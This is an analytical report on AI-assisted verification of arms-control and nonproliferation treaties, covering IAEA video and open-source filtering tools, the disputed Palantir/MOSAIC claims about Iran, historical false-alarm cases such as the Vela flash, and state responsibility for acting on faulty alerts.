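The clearest published figures are for video review. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has built a video review tool called Next Generation Model Trainer. Euratom, the EU's safeguards inspectorate, is now introducing it at nuclear installations across the EU.

The tool trains a separate model for each camera and each area of interest in its view. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons: no ready-made models exist for the objects that matter, plants differ greatly, and labelling images takes a long time. A large vision network, already trained on other pictures, turns each image into a set of numbers, which a small classifier uses to sort the image as relevant or irrelevant. The tool selects the images it would learn most from,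 inspectors label them, and the tool copies those labels to similar images. Six of the paper's 16 authors work at the IAEA, and the team tested the method at the inspectorates.

According to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026), the tool can cut the events that need close manual review from 700 in six months to 11, or by 98%. This figure measures saved work, and would be the same even if one of the 689 discarded events had been a diversion. The Centre, which developed the tool, says the tool still spots everything that matters, but gives no miss rate.

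Inspectors can check such a claim by opening a random sample of the discarded events. If they opened 60 of the 689 and found nothing relevant, the 689 could still include about 32 relevant events, at the usual 95% confidence level. To lower that number to three, they would have to open about 435 and would lose most of the saving in review work. The Centre describes lengthy testing with the inspectors before a model goes into use, so Euratom presumably has better evidence than the 98%. Publishing that evidence would let other governments judge the tool.

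Because inspectors label the images, they are developers as well as operators. An inspector who marks a type of crane movement as irrelevant is deciding how the model will treat every later movement of that type in front of that camera. Inspectors' labels are probably better than those of an outside contractor, who wouldn't know the plant. But if a model later misses something, the inspector reviewing the footage may face the consequences of labels a colleague made two years earlier.

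In 2021, an IAEA working group discussed the balance between missed events and false alarms. *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* (Sokolov, 2021) concluded that training for surveillance needs to penalise missed events. The group also considered programs that check spent reactor fuel by its gamma radiation or by the blue glow it gives off under water. These programs were sometimes as accurate as traditional instruments, but not accurate enough to be the sole basis for a decision. More recently, *FATCAT* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues) tested models that search surveillance images from a typed description, with a person reviewing the results.

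Open sources supply far more material. The IAEA (2018) reported collecting 140 million items a year, compared with tens of thousands in the past. If all 870 people in the department did nothing but read, each would have to read about 440 items every day of the year. A program called the Open Source Information System therefore searches the web continuously, and analysts review, tag and annotate what it collects. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that the Agency has also built prototypes that rank new documents by predicted relevance and sort them by stage of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as mining or enrichment.

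Ranking matters more than searching because it determines which documents an analyst gets to before the end of the day. Keyword searches also miss any document that uses different words. A good ranking model could find a paper on "rotor dynamics" that an analyst searching for "centrifuge" would miss.

The Agency acquires far fewer satellite images. It acquired 1,768 in 2023 and more than 2,800 in 2025, or about eight a day. Analysts can look at that many themselves, so the case for automation is weaker than with video. Software helps mainly with change detection, which compares two images of a site to find what has appeared or gone. Oak Ridge National Laboratory lists satellite images among the data the Agency already processes with some machine learning, but reports a shortage of labelled examples, which only experts can produce. The need for automation would grow if the Agency began to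 search whole countries for undeclared sites.

### A workshop report and a promise of rules

In January 2025, the Department of Safeguards invited 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI tools. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), credits AI with gains in ranking open sources and reviewing footage, but says it cannot replace the Agency's analysts and inspectors, "nor recommend safeguards conclusions".

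The second part is stricter than the usual demand for a human in the loop, because it would rule out a system in which the software proposes a finding and an official approves it. But "cannot" could mean that today's programs are not good enough, in which case better ones could remove the limit, or that the Agency should not allow it, however good the programs become. The summary supports both readings, since it describes false but plausible answers as an inevitable feature of current generative AI and also calls for human control of the findings and conclusions.

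The experts also recommended small, transparent models for well-defined tasks, and in-house tests of whether a satellite-image model works under safeguards conditions. For questions about documents, they discussed retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model first looks up relevant documents and then cites them in its answer. An analyst can open the cited documents but cannot tell from them which others the search missed.

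None of this binds the Agency. A disclaimer attributes the views in the summary to the participants, though the department planned to use the results in its strategy and internal AI policies. A year later, the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) announced SGAi, an initiative to find uses for AI and ensure responsible use "through policies, procedures and governance". This commits the Agency to having rules, but a state would need the rules themselves to complain about a particular tool.

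*Establishing Ethical Guidelines for Applying Artificial Intelligence to IAEA Safeguards*, by researchers at two US nuclear laboratories, proposes a framework based on an imaginary system that looks for signs of diversion. The programme for the IAEA's *Symposium on International Safeguards 2026* (2026) included a session topic on overseeing AI tools throughout their working life. Asked in July 2026 whether he would use AI in his job, Grossi said that of course he would, but that the final decision must stay with a human, according to РИА Новости's *Гросси призвал при развитии ИИ оставить решения за человеком* (2026).

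The 2026 plans would also use software in work closer to the final judgement. The department wants tools that make state evaluation more efficient, and information systems that help analysts notice significant changes in a country's nuclear fuel cycle. Such a change may lead the Agency to revise its plan for that country, including inspections. The software would therefore influence where inspectors go, and so what evidence they bring back, though it would still not recommend a conclusion.

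### Mosaic, Palantir and the war of June 2025

The accusation that software had produced the case against Iran spread quickly after the attack. The Ron Paul Institute's *The key nuclear allegation that started the war* (2025) relayed a claim by the outlet DD Geopolitics that "Palantir's Mosaic platform" had shaped Grossi's report of 31 May. Palantir is an American data-analysis company that works for the US military and intelligence agencies. According to the claim, the platform flagged anomalies at two Iranian sites, Fordow and Lavisan-Shian, and repeated old allegations about a third, Turquzabad. It supposedly did this by inferring hostile intent from indirect signs, as it had with insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan.

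The article cites no document that connects the software to the report. It mentions papers that Iran leaked on 12 June, which Iran said showed Grossi sharing Mosaic outputs with Israel. Even if genuine, the papers would be evidence of who received the Agency's information, which is a serious matter but separate from any link between the software and the report. The DD Geopolitics passage also dates the Board's resolution to 6 June, six days too early.

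Many of the critics cite a Bloomberg report of May 2018, where the story began. As ScheerPost's *Palantir's Shadow War on Iran* (2025) retells it, Mosaic was the "analytical core" of the Agency's work in Iran and helped inspectors plan and justify unscheduled visits. ZNetwork adds that the software processed some 400 million "digital objects", along with files that Israel's intelligence service, Mossad, had stolen from Tehran. Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group worried at the time that a little false information from Mossad could set off a series of needless inspections. ScheerPost's *The IAEA's MOSAIC Weapon* (2025) goes further, describing Mosaic as a "predictive system" that absorbed all the data from the inspections.

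MOSAIC (Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology) was an IAEA project that ran from 2015 to 2018 and cost €41 million. Abazi and Coyne (2018) explain in *The Modernization of Safeguards Information Technology (MOSAIC)* that it replaced a 20-year-old mainframe with applications written for the IAEA's safeguards department. By the IAEA's count, 150 in-house professionals developed more than 20 of these applications, which process states' declarations, help plan inspections, collect open-source information, and let inspectors read old files on a screen instead of going to the filing room.

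MOSAIC is the name of an office-wide computer overhaul, so a sentence such as "Mosaic flagged Fordow" treats the whole project as a single algorithm. The Iraq story cannot be true of MOSAIC either, because the project began in 2015 as a replacement for the Agency's mainframe. The story better fits Palantir's commercial software, which, according to MintPress News, American forces used in Iraq and Afghanistan to avoid roadside bombs.

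That does not rule out a Palantir product inside MOSAIC. PassBlue's *Palantir, Seemingly Everywhere All at Once* (2025) reports that the Agency contracted the company in 2015 as part of the project, and puts the project's cost at $50 million. The Agency's 2018 announcement does not mention Palantir. At 2018 exchange rates, €41 million was a little under $50 million, so the figure that critics attach to Palantir's "AI system" is probably the cost of the entire project. These accounts do not make clear how much of that money went to Palantir, what it paid for, or whether the Agency still used the product in 2025.

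Grossi has rejected the accusation more than once. UNifeed's *UN / IAEA Grossi Presser* (2025), the UN's record of his press conference on 29 October 2025, reports that, in reply to a journalist from Iran's state news agency, he "vigorously" rejected the idea that an IAEA report had led to a war. He said the report contained "nothing fundamentally different" from what the Agency had been reporting for many years. Citizen Portal's *Grossi* (2025), a machine-written summary that warns of possible errors, covers his reply about Palantir at the same press conference. It quotes him as dismissing the notion of "some mysterious AI platform" whose conclusions the Agency follows blindly, and says he described AI as a way to filter and order sources. That November, he told France 24 that "our findings are made by human inspectors, not machines", according to Iran International's *IAEA chief says Iran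 still capable of building nuclear weapons* (2025).

Some of this dispute is open to outside checking, and some of it is not.

| Question | What would settle it | Who can look |
|---|---|---|
| Did the May report make new allegations? | The Agency's earlier reports on Iran | Anyone |
| Was there uranium at undeclared sites? | Laboratory results from the samples | The Agency and its laboratories |
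| What did Palantir supply, and was it in use in 2025? | The contract and a list of installed software | The Agency and Palantir |
| Did software point to a site before any person did? | Dated alerts and analysts' notes | The Agency |

The earlier reports count heavily against the critics. In 2019, the Agency told the Board that samples inspectors had taken at Turquzabad that year contained particles of processed uranium. The Board was still waiting for a full explanation in 2025. Software may have influenced where inspectors took samples, but it had no effect on whether uranium was present there. Inspectors also verified another central fact of the case, Iran's stock of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, shortly before the war.

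Israel's prime minister had also named Turquzabad in a speech to the UN in September 2018, months before the inspectors took their samples. Governments may give the Agency information under Article VIII.A of its Statute, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory notes that investigations of undeclared activities have started from such tips. A tip from a rival's intelligence service is a better-documented route for outside influence on the Iran case than an algorithm, and Vaez's concern about false data from Mossad would apply equally if the Agency used only paper records.

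The claim that the allegation started the war is weak too, and the Ron Paul Institute's own article contains some of the evidence against it. It quotes one Israeli commentator who doubts that anyone had detected an Iranian breakthrough to a bomb, and another who dates the planning of the assassinations to the previous September. If so, the resolution served at most as a justification. Alvira cites reports that Israel timed its strikes to follow the vote. Grossi's denial does not really answer that point, because even an accurate and cautious finding can be useful to a government that has already decided to attack. On 17 June, four days after the bombing began, Grossi told CNN that the Agency had no evidence of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon.

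A narrower suspicion remains that Palantir's software, or some other program, may have affected which Iranian sites and documents the analysts examined over the years. Nothing in the public record shows that it affected the choice of sites behind the 2025 finding. The logs that could show whether it did are rightly confidential, because the same system holds the nuclear secrets of every state under safeguards, including Iran's.

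### Who answers for what nobody saw

Grossi's reply that humans draw the conclusions deals well with irrelevant documents that a program ranks too high, because an analyst can read and discard them. But analysts cannot judge a relevant document if the program ranks it so low that they never read it. If the Agency missed an enrichment plant for this reason, the Director General could not truthfully say that his inspectors had weighed the evidence.

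Selection can also harm an accused state, even when every document is genuine and an analyst reads them carefully. Suppose the Agency collects 100 documents about a metal workshop. Ten hint at nuclear work, and the other 90 are about pumps and car parts. A filter for nuclear relevance lets through all ten suspicious documents and five ordinary ones. Two-thirds of the analyst's 15 documents now look suspicious, compared with a tenth of the whole collection.

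The analyst can correct for this by knowing how often the filter passes ordinary documents. If it passes only one in 18, the five on the desk represent 90, and the site again looks like an ordinary workshop. Without that rate, the analyst cannot tell whether the site is suspicious or the filter's selection makes it look that way. A person's conclusion is therefore independent of the filter only to the extent that the person knows how it selects documents, and in most organisations only the developers know that.

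In the Agency's defence, when its staff collected tens of thousands of items a year themselves, they missed nearly all of what existed, and their choice of search terms and newspapers shaped what they found. Software has almost certainly widened their view. But an analyst who picked bad search terms could at least list them when questioned. With a ranking model, the selection depends partly on training labels that several people supplied and partly on a cut-off that someone set, and perhaps none of them thought they were making a decision about Iran.

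Even the number of discarded items is uncertain. In the spring of 2018, Grossi's predecessor, Yukiya Amano, spoke of collecting over a million open-source items a month, as quoted in ScheerPost's account of the Palantir affair. That rate is about a tenth of the 140 million items a year that the Agency announced at the end of the project. He may have been counting what was left after a first round of filtering. If so, the software had removed about nine in ten items before an analyst started work.

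"Humans conclude" therefore makes the Director General answerable for the report and each government answerable for its vote, but it names no owner for the filter. Any alert threshold needs one. The owner could have people read a random sample of what each tool discards, and report the miss rate to the evaluation groups. States could then ask about that rate at the Board, which matters because the Agency's legal immunity largely keeps them from taking it to court. Random inspections also help, because evidence from a randomly chosen visit does not depend on what an earlier program flagged. The department's 2026 plans include tools for choosing inspections and items at random.

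This safeguard is weakest where inspectors cannot go. Grossi said in September 2026 that the Agency had done no field verification in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *AIEA estima que capacidade de energia nuclear pode mais que triplicar* (2026). Without access, much more of what the Agency knows comes from satellite images and open sources, which software helps to sort. The Agency has not tried to replace the missing inspections with inferences from these sources. It wrote to Iran in January that without declarations and access it would be unable to conclude that no declared material had been diverted, as the IAEA (2026) later reported to the Board. Under paragraph 19, the Board could act on that admission alone.

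## National judgements made without international inspectors

The IAEA's Director General has to tell the Board of Governors when the agency cannot verify something. A government that monitors a rival with its own satellites and seismometers has no such board to report to. It collects the evidence, interprets it and announces the result, and it may strongly prefer one result. Most governments do all this in secret. The United States is the best-documented exception, because its law requires a yearly report on which countries are complying with which agreements.

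### How Washington reaches a finding

Section 403 of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act (22 U.S.C. 2593a) requires the President to send Congress a report by 15 April each year, assessing in detail whether the United States and other countries are keeping their arms control agreements. The Secretary of State prepares the report in consultation with the Secretaries of Defense and Energy and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and the head of US intelligence must agree to it.

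A finding begins as an intelligence assessment, in which the agencies set out what they think happened and how sure they are. State Department officials and lawyers then compare the assessment with the treaty. In the tenth-launcher example, the agencies would judge whether the vehicle was a launcher, and the lawyers would judge whether its presence had broken a reporting deadline. Other departments comment on the draft. Some officials may want to declare a violation so that their own country can build a weapon the treaty forbids, while others may want more time for talks. The intelligence chief has the power of concurrence and so can refuse to endorse a report that overstates the evidence, whereas the Secretary of Defense can object and still be overruled.

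The President submits the report and so takes political responsibility for its findings. The Secretary of State answers for its preparation. The analyst who first looked at the image stays anonymous. Congress wrote the reporting law long before modern machine learning, so it doesn't require the report to mention that a program picked out the image.

Congress has some oversight of the result. The public text may leave out secret evidence, but the government must then summarise the intelligence on possible violations in a classified annex. Once a report raises a significant compliance issue, later reports must keep discussing it until the government has resolved it and explained the resolution to the committees. Members of Congress can also question how officials used the intelligence. In May 2019, three Democratic chairmen of House committees wrote to Secretary of State Mike Pompeo to ask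 whether politics had slanted that year's report on Iran.

The accused state has much weaker rights. It can deny the finding in public, as Russia's foreign ministry regularly does, or take it to the treaty's consultative body if there is one. It has no right to see the evidence or to appeal. In 2013, the United States asked Russia about a cruise missile that it believed Russia had tested at a range the INF Treaty banned, and it made the accusation public in its 2014 compliance report. Russia replied that it could not tell which missile the Americans meant. To protect its sources, the United States did not publicly identify the missile, the 9M729, until late 2017. Russia then acknowledged the missile but denied that it broke the range limit, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

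Some findings of non-compliance require no sensor data. In January 2023, the US State Department found that Russia was not complying with New START because it had refused both inspections and a meeting of the treaty's consultative commission. According to *Inspections Without Inspectors*, a Federation of American Scientists study, inspections rarely uncover a direct violation, and a refusal to cooperate or explain is a better sign of non-compliance.

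Two years later, with no inspectors in Russia, the State Department still assessed "with high confidence" that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. The study infers that remote monitoring could have detected a significant violation. This is plausible for silos and bombers, but the assessment rests partly on secret evidence, and finding no violation does not show that monitoring would have detected one.

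### A tremor near a Russian test site

Two older American cases show what can happen when officials make a political judgement about a signal from an instrument. Both used conventional sensors and signal processing rather than modern AI, and people interpreted the results.

In the summer of 1997, US intelligence was watching activity at Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where the Soviet Union had tested nuclear weapons. Russia had signed the test-ban treaty the year before. On 16 August, seismic stations recorded an event of about magnitude 3.5 in the region, and the first estimates placed it near the test site. The Clinton administration asked Moscow for an explanation. On 28 August, The Washington Times reported that US officials suspected a nuclear test. Russia said the event was an undersea earthquake.

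Seismologists inside and outside government then analysed data from more stations and placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site. Scandinavian stations had also recorded a smaller event in almost the same spot about four hours later, which looked like an aftershock. The CIA asked a panel of outside experts to review the case, and in early November the agency accepted that the event had happened at sea and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity on the islands. It would not say whether the event was an earthquake or an explosion, although most seismologists who studied it thought it was an earthquake.

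The mistake took eleven weeks to correct. It is easy to understand, because two separate sources appeared to support each other. Satellites showed activity at a test site, and seismometers recorded a shock in the same part of the Arctic. But the activity was on land and the shock was out at sea, so they were separate events. An analyst who already expected a test would have been inclined to place a shock of uncertain location at the test site.

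No official is publicly known to have lost a job over the accusation. It harmed the test-ban treaty more. The treaty's opponents cited the affair as proof that nobody could verify a ban, since the government had needed months to decide what one small tremor was. Its supporters pointed out that seismologists had located a very small event well enough to clear Russia. Both sides had their facts right. The Senate rejected the treaty two years after the accusation.

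A government today would have far better seismic data, because the Vienna network was only a prototype in 1997, but it could still repeat the error. If a program that combines satellite and seismic data raises an alert because two suspicious events occurred in one region in one week, the operator must check how far apart they were and how often such coincidences occur when nobody is testing.

### A double flash over the southern ocean

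The United States built the Vela satellites to watch for nuclear tests in space and in the atmosphere. Some carried bhangmeters, light sensors that record how brightness changes over thousandths of a second. A nuclear explosion in air produces two flashes. The fireball first shines brightly, then the shock wave around it becomes opaque and hides it. As the shock wave expands and cools, the fireball shows through again for longer. Few natural sources produce this pattern at such brightness.

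On 22 September 1979, an ageing Vela satellite recorded a double flash that seemed to come from the ocean between southern Africa and Antarctica. Vela satellites had recorded 41 double flashes before, all from nuclear explosions. Within weeks, US intelligence agencies had high confidence that somebody had set off a small nuclear device, probably of less than three kilotons. Suspicion fell on South Africa and Israel, which both denied responsibility. Both were parties to the 1963 treaty that bans tests in the atmosphere, so an explosion by either would have broken it.

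ABC News broke the story in October. The White House then convened a panel of scientists led by Jack Ruina of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The panel noticed that the satellite's two bhangmeters gave readings of the second flash that differed in a way not seen in earlier explosions. Aircraft searching for radioactive debris had found none. In 1980, the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, although it could not rule one out. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked off debris that glinted in sunlight near the sensors.

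Other government scientists disagreed. Those at the Naval Research Laboratory detected underwater sounds that they thought came from an explosion. In February 1980, President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary, which he published 30 years later, that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb. In 2018, Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that the same underwater signals, and traces of radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, pointed to a nuclear explosion. Many specialists now think it was a nuclear test, but no government has admitted to one and the US government has never formally withdrawn the panel's conclusion.

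The sensor had correctly recognised explosions in all 41 earlier flashes, but those came from large, well-confirmed tests, and it could still be wrong about a faint signal late in its life. The panel also considered the many unexplained flashes that Vela satellites had recorded over the years, which looked less like explosions. If enough of these flashes occur, one may eventually resemble a bomb's.

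Carter had reasons to welcome doubt. He had just brokered peace between Israel and Egypt, an election was approaching, and under US law, countries that tested a nuclear device risked losing aid. This does not prove that the panel slanted its findings. Its members were eminent scientists, and the government released a version of their report for others to criticize. But the White House chose the reviewers and would have had to act on a different finding. An independent body with access to the same data would have been easier to believe, whatever it concluded.

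Nobody is known to have suffered any consequence for being wrong about the Vela flash. Either the agencies raised a false alarm or the panel explained away a real test, and until someone can show which, nobody can fairly hold either group to account for its answer. People can still ask how each group reached its answer, but only because the readings and much of the reasoning survive.

### Making a satellite's job easier

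Igor Morić of Princeton University and Matt Korda published *Inspections Without Inspectors* in November 2025, three months before New START expired. They propose "cooperative technical means", under which each side would actively help the other monitor it by satellite, whereas national technical means require only that it not interfere.

Both governments would first resume exchanging data on where their weapons are. Each would then expose certain things to the other's satellites.

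| What satellites would watch | What the watched state would do | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Open doors that the other side selects, within a set time window | A decoy or cover could make a silo look loaded or empty |
| Submarines in port | Open the missile hatches, and announce departures from underground bases | In 30-centimetre images, missile canisters and water seals can look alike |
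| Mobile launchers | Mark them and park them in the open at their bases | Launchers on patrol remain hidden |
| Heavy bombers | Paint an identifying code on the wings or fuselage | Only optical images can show the code, and clouds block them |
| Warheads on missiles | Uncover the missile's front section | A satellite cannot distinguish a warhead from a decoy |
| Warhead stores | Ban undeclared heavy traffic at the site | A few weapons could leave between satellite passes |

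AI has two main uses in this plan. Radar satellites would monitor air bases at night and through cloud, and an algorithm would detect, classify and count the bombers. When the sky cleared, the system would direct a sharper optical satellite to the same base to read the codes. Remote inspectors would compare these codes with the other side's declarations.

The painted code makes this task much safer. Without it, an algorithm has to classify an aircraft under the treaty by its shape. The fin that identifies a nuclear-capable B-52, for example, is about 30 centimetres long, or a single pixel in a good commercial image. With a code, the algorithm only has to find the aircraft, and a person can read the code. If the algorithm counts a transport plane as a bomber, that person should notice that the code is missing and catch the mistake before it reaches diplomats.

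At warhead stores, an algorithm would look for signs of movement that no satellite had imaged directly. A radar satellite measures both the strength of the returning signal and its phase, which depends on the exact distance to the ground. If nothing has moved between two passes, the measurements match closely. If a truck has driven over compacted sand, they differ along its tracks. States could help by covering the access roads with sand or laying metal chains across them, and the algorithm would alert the inspectors to anything unusual. The inspectors would still need an explanation from the host state, because an alert shows that something heavy moved but not whether the truck carried warheads or a new boiler.

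The study cites an estimate that loading one large Russian missile, the SS-18, into its silo takes about 12 hours. Since satellites follow predictable orbits, a country could cheat by starting just after a satellite had passed. The other side would need passes less than 12 hours apart to be sure of catching some of the work.

Remote inspections would not disturb a base much, so the parties could agree to more of them than New START's 18 visits a year. Suppose a state declares 100 silos empty and secretly loads five. If the other side picks ten silos at random, it has a 42% chance of including at least one of the five. If it picks 40, the chance is 93%. Both figures assume that a satellite can tell a loaded silo from an empty one. Morić and Korda think this is feasible at a resolution of about ten centimetres, in good weather and with the host's agreement, but say that nobody knows whether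 today's commercial satellites could do it reliably.

The proposal includes a body like New START's consultative commission, which could clear up a misunderstanding about an anomaly but could not impose a finding, because it had no neutral judge and neither side could outvote the other. If Russia's explanation for the tracks in the sand did not convince Washington, the case would go back through the intelligence agencies and the State Department. Morić and Korda would also accept an informal arrangement, under which a state that exceeded the limits would break a political promise rather than a treaty.

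The plan's use of commercial images is its strongest feature for accountability. A government that relies on secret satellites often cannot show its evidence without revealing their capabilities. It could give a commercial image to the accused state or publish it, so that other experts could check whether the supposed launcher is something else, such as a crane. But the image alone would not show why the software selected it. If the two sides use different algorithms and thresholds, they may also argue about an alert that only one of them received. They could avoid some of these problems by agreeing in advance which kinds of alert justify a question and how soon the other side must answer.

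### An AI system for biological weapons

Satellites are not much help in detecting biological weapons, which can fit in a freezer. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans states from developing or keeping such weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Negotiators spent years trying to create one, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. On 23 September 2025, President Donald Trump unexpectedly told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust".

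He did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it. Interpreting its alerts would be a harder problem. The launcher in the earlier example can be counted, and a sharper image can settle whether it is there. Under the convention, however, the same object may be legal or illegal depending on why someone has it. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) calls this the general purpose criterion. The convention prohibits anything relevant to it unless the holder has a permitted purpose and the types and quantities fit that purpose.

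A program that searches trade records and scientific papers might flag a company that has bought a large fermenter, a freeze-dryer and a dangerous bacterium. The company may be making a weapon or a vaccine against one. An inspector who visits will confirm that the company has all three but still won't know which it is making. Measuring the company's stock of the bacterium doesn't help much either, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one small vial and quickly destroy it again.

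Such evidence is weak. Suppose that one laboratory in 10,000 works on weapons, that every weapons laboratory has this equipment, and that 30% of innocent ones have it too. Even a program that recognises the equipment perfectly would raise the chance that a flagged laboratory is making weapons only from one in 10,000 to about one in 3,000. To do better, it would need evidence of purpose, such as military funding or a sudden halt in publications, but legitimate research on defences against biological weapons often has both. Developers would also struggle to train the program, because there are few confirmed weapons programmes to learn from.

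Analysts can misidentify equipment even when they can examine it directly. In 2003, US forces in Iraq captured two trailers fitted with tanks and pipes. In May of that year, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency published a paper identifying them as mobile plants for biological agents, which seemed to confirm a claim the US government had made before the invasion. The US-led Iraq Survey Group later examined the trailers and concluded that they were almost certainly for making hydrogen, probably for weather balloons. The error came from analysts who expected to find a weapons plant, not from software misreading an image.

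After Trump's announcement, Fluegel (2025) reported in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that some specialists increasingly think true verification of the convention may be impossible. Others are enthusiastic about what AI could contribute, though nobody in the field expects it to solve the verification problem alone. It could, for instance, search open sources for hints of secret programmes or help countries with few specialists complete the voluntary reports that members exchange. Fluegel urged governments to treat the speech as a political opening, since Washington had resisted verification proposals for decades and Russia quickly called this one "brilliant".

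*How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, points out that AI could improve how the convention's members collect and compare information but cannot create a verification regime they have never agreed to. That seems right, and it also affects accountability. The IAEA's inspectors work under an agreed mandate and report to the agency's Board. An AI alert about a suspicious laboratory would have no such reporting route under the convention. A member can complain to the UN Security Council, as Russia did in 2022 when it accused the United States of military biological work in Ukraine. Two Council members voted to investigate, three voted against and ten abstained, so the complaint failed without anyone establishing the facts to both sides' satisfaction.

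It is hard for one of the parties to make a tool that "everyone can trust". In its compliance reports, the US State Department has in recent years accused Russia and North Korea of keeping offensive biological weapons programmes. If American developers chose the training data and an American agency ran the tool, Russian officials would see an alert about a Russian laboratory as the same accusation with a probability attached. Russia could hardly test the tool without access to its data and methods, but full access might help a state that was cheating to evade detection.

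The promise produced little in the following year. *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026), a post on The Trench, a blog about biological and chemical disarmament, notes that Trump gave the subject less than two minutes of a 58-minute speech and that the US government published no plan. The government submitted no working paper on the idea to the convention's meetings that December, where members were discussing verification. It held a lunchtime event instead, and the flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (2025), listed three questions, including "What exactly is AI?"

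The main speaker, Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno, listed several uses for AI, including flagging problematic research, monitoring supply chains and screening orders for synthetic DNA. All of these could produce useful alerts, but most would help countries police their own laboratories rather than check each other's. DiNanno also called for new thinking on verification but did not connect it to AI. According to The Trench, the speakers sidestepped audience questions about how to ensure that AI worked for verification and how to keep confidence in it from eroding.

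Diplomatic work has continued without an American AI plan at its centre. In February 2026, the United States proposed limiting future talks on verification to the convention's first two articles, which contain the ban and the duty to destroy existing weapons. Many delegations wanted a wider scope. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a day-by-day account, reports that in August the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the text on verification, but it mentions no US proposal for an AI system. The chairman's opening remarks described AI as a source of both danger and opportunity, because researchers had used it to design new viruses.

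By the end of August, delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of their draft report. The draft would set up another working group to discuss compliance and verification after a review conference in 2027. Delegates had five days of negotiations left, scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, and any one country could still block the whole text.

Washington may also lack the staff to design a verification system. UNN's *The Trump administration fears that AI could facilitate the creation of biological* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Washington Post, says the White House had about 30 biosecurity specialists at the end of Joe Biden's presidency. By August 2026 it relied on a handful of people, including a junior fellow without access to classified information and a part-time employee of the research organisation RAND. Other departments have their own experts, but somebody has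 to coordinate their work.

Trump returned to the General Assembly in September 2026 and rejected international regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme", according to The Standard's *Trump beats 'America first' drum at UN as allies tread carefully*. He could refuse global rules for commercial AI and still support a shared AI tool for one treaty. But other countries would want a say in how developers trained and tested that tool, and in who reviewed its alerts, before they let it help decide whether they were making biological weapons.

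## Dividing responsibility among developers, operators and decision-makers

Before accepting a shared AI tool, other countries would also want to know who would have to make amends if it led to a false accusation. When a government acts on an alert, international law clearly treats the action as the state's, whoever wrote the software. The law is much less help to an accused state that wants compensation, or to a parliament that wants to know which of fifty people made the mistake.

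### When a state answers for an alert

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted the general rules on state responsibility in August 2001. The text, in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001), is not a treaty, but international courts regularly apply many of the articles as customary law. Under Article 2, a state commits a wrongful act when its conduct breaches one of its international obligations. A state that accuses another therefore has to show that the conduct was the other state's and that it breached an obligation.

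Attributing conduct to a state is relatively easy. Article 4 covers every organ of the state, whatever its rank, so a junior image analyst's work counts as the state's just as a minister's does. Article 5 adds private bodies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, and Article 8 adds people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. If a company's staff review alerts under an intelligence agency's direction, their work is the state's conduct too. If a company merely sold the agency a program, the company's work is not the state's conduct, but the agency's decision to act on the program's output still is.

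The articles on state responsibility do not mention software, but they still apply when officials use it. A program is a tool, like a telescope, and a government can't escape responsibility because its tool was faulty. It can't disown a careless analyst either. Article 7 attributes official acts to the state even when the official exceeded their authority or ignored instructions.

If a state makes an accusation because an ally's software flagged a launcher, the accusing state answers for it. Under Article 16, the ally would share responsibility only if it knew the circumstances of a wrongful act and the act would also have been wrongful had the ally done it. An ally that honestly passed on a bad alert would not meet those conditions.

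Finding a broken rule is harder, because international law does not generally forbid an honest but mistaken accusation. It also allows many unfriendly acts. In its draft commentary on the articles, the International Law Commission (2001) lists limits on diplomatic contacts, various embargoes and the withdrawal of voluntary aid as acts that may break no obligation. A government can take these steps in response to a faulty alert or without any alert.

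The legal risk begins when the government stops performing one of its own obligations. Suppose the accuser in the launcher example suspends the data exchange that the treaty requires until the other side removes its tenth launcher. This is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that the law excuses as a response to another state's wrongful act. Under the Commission's conditions, a countermeasure must not involve force, must be proportionate and temporary, and must follow a demand that the other side comply. Above all, the other side must actually have broken the law. A state that relies on its own assessment "acts at its peril", as the Commission puts it, so if the launcher turns out to be a crane, the accuser has broken the treaty by suspending the exchange.

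Good faith does not excuse a state that acts on an unjustified belief. In an arbitration between the United States and France over air services, the tribunal remarked that each state establishes its own legal situation towards others. The Commission warned against reading this remark as permission to act on such a belief.

A government that had to defend a countermeasure would also carry the burden of proof, according to CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Estonia. The exact standard is unsettled, but tribunals tend to ask for clear and convincing evidence, which in practice means the claim is "substantially more likely than not" to be true. A score of 0.87 does not show that the evidence meets this standard, because the score is not the probability of a violation. After a single alert from the earlier program with a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of a violation is 4.5%, which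 would fall far short. The 82% chance reached after an independent second test might satisfy a tribunal.

A government can avoid this problem by leaving the treaty. Most nuclear arms control treaties let a party withdraw after three or six months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. Because the party makes that decision itself, a government takes a greater legal risk by suspending a data exchange over a bad alert than by withdrawing from the treaty.

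### Claims against an international organisation

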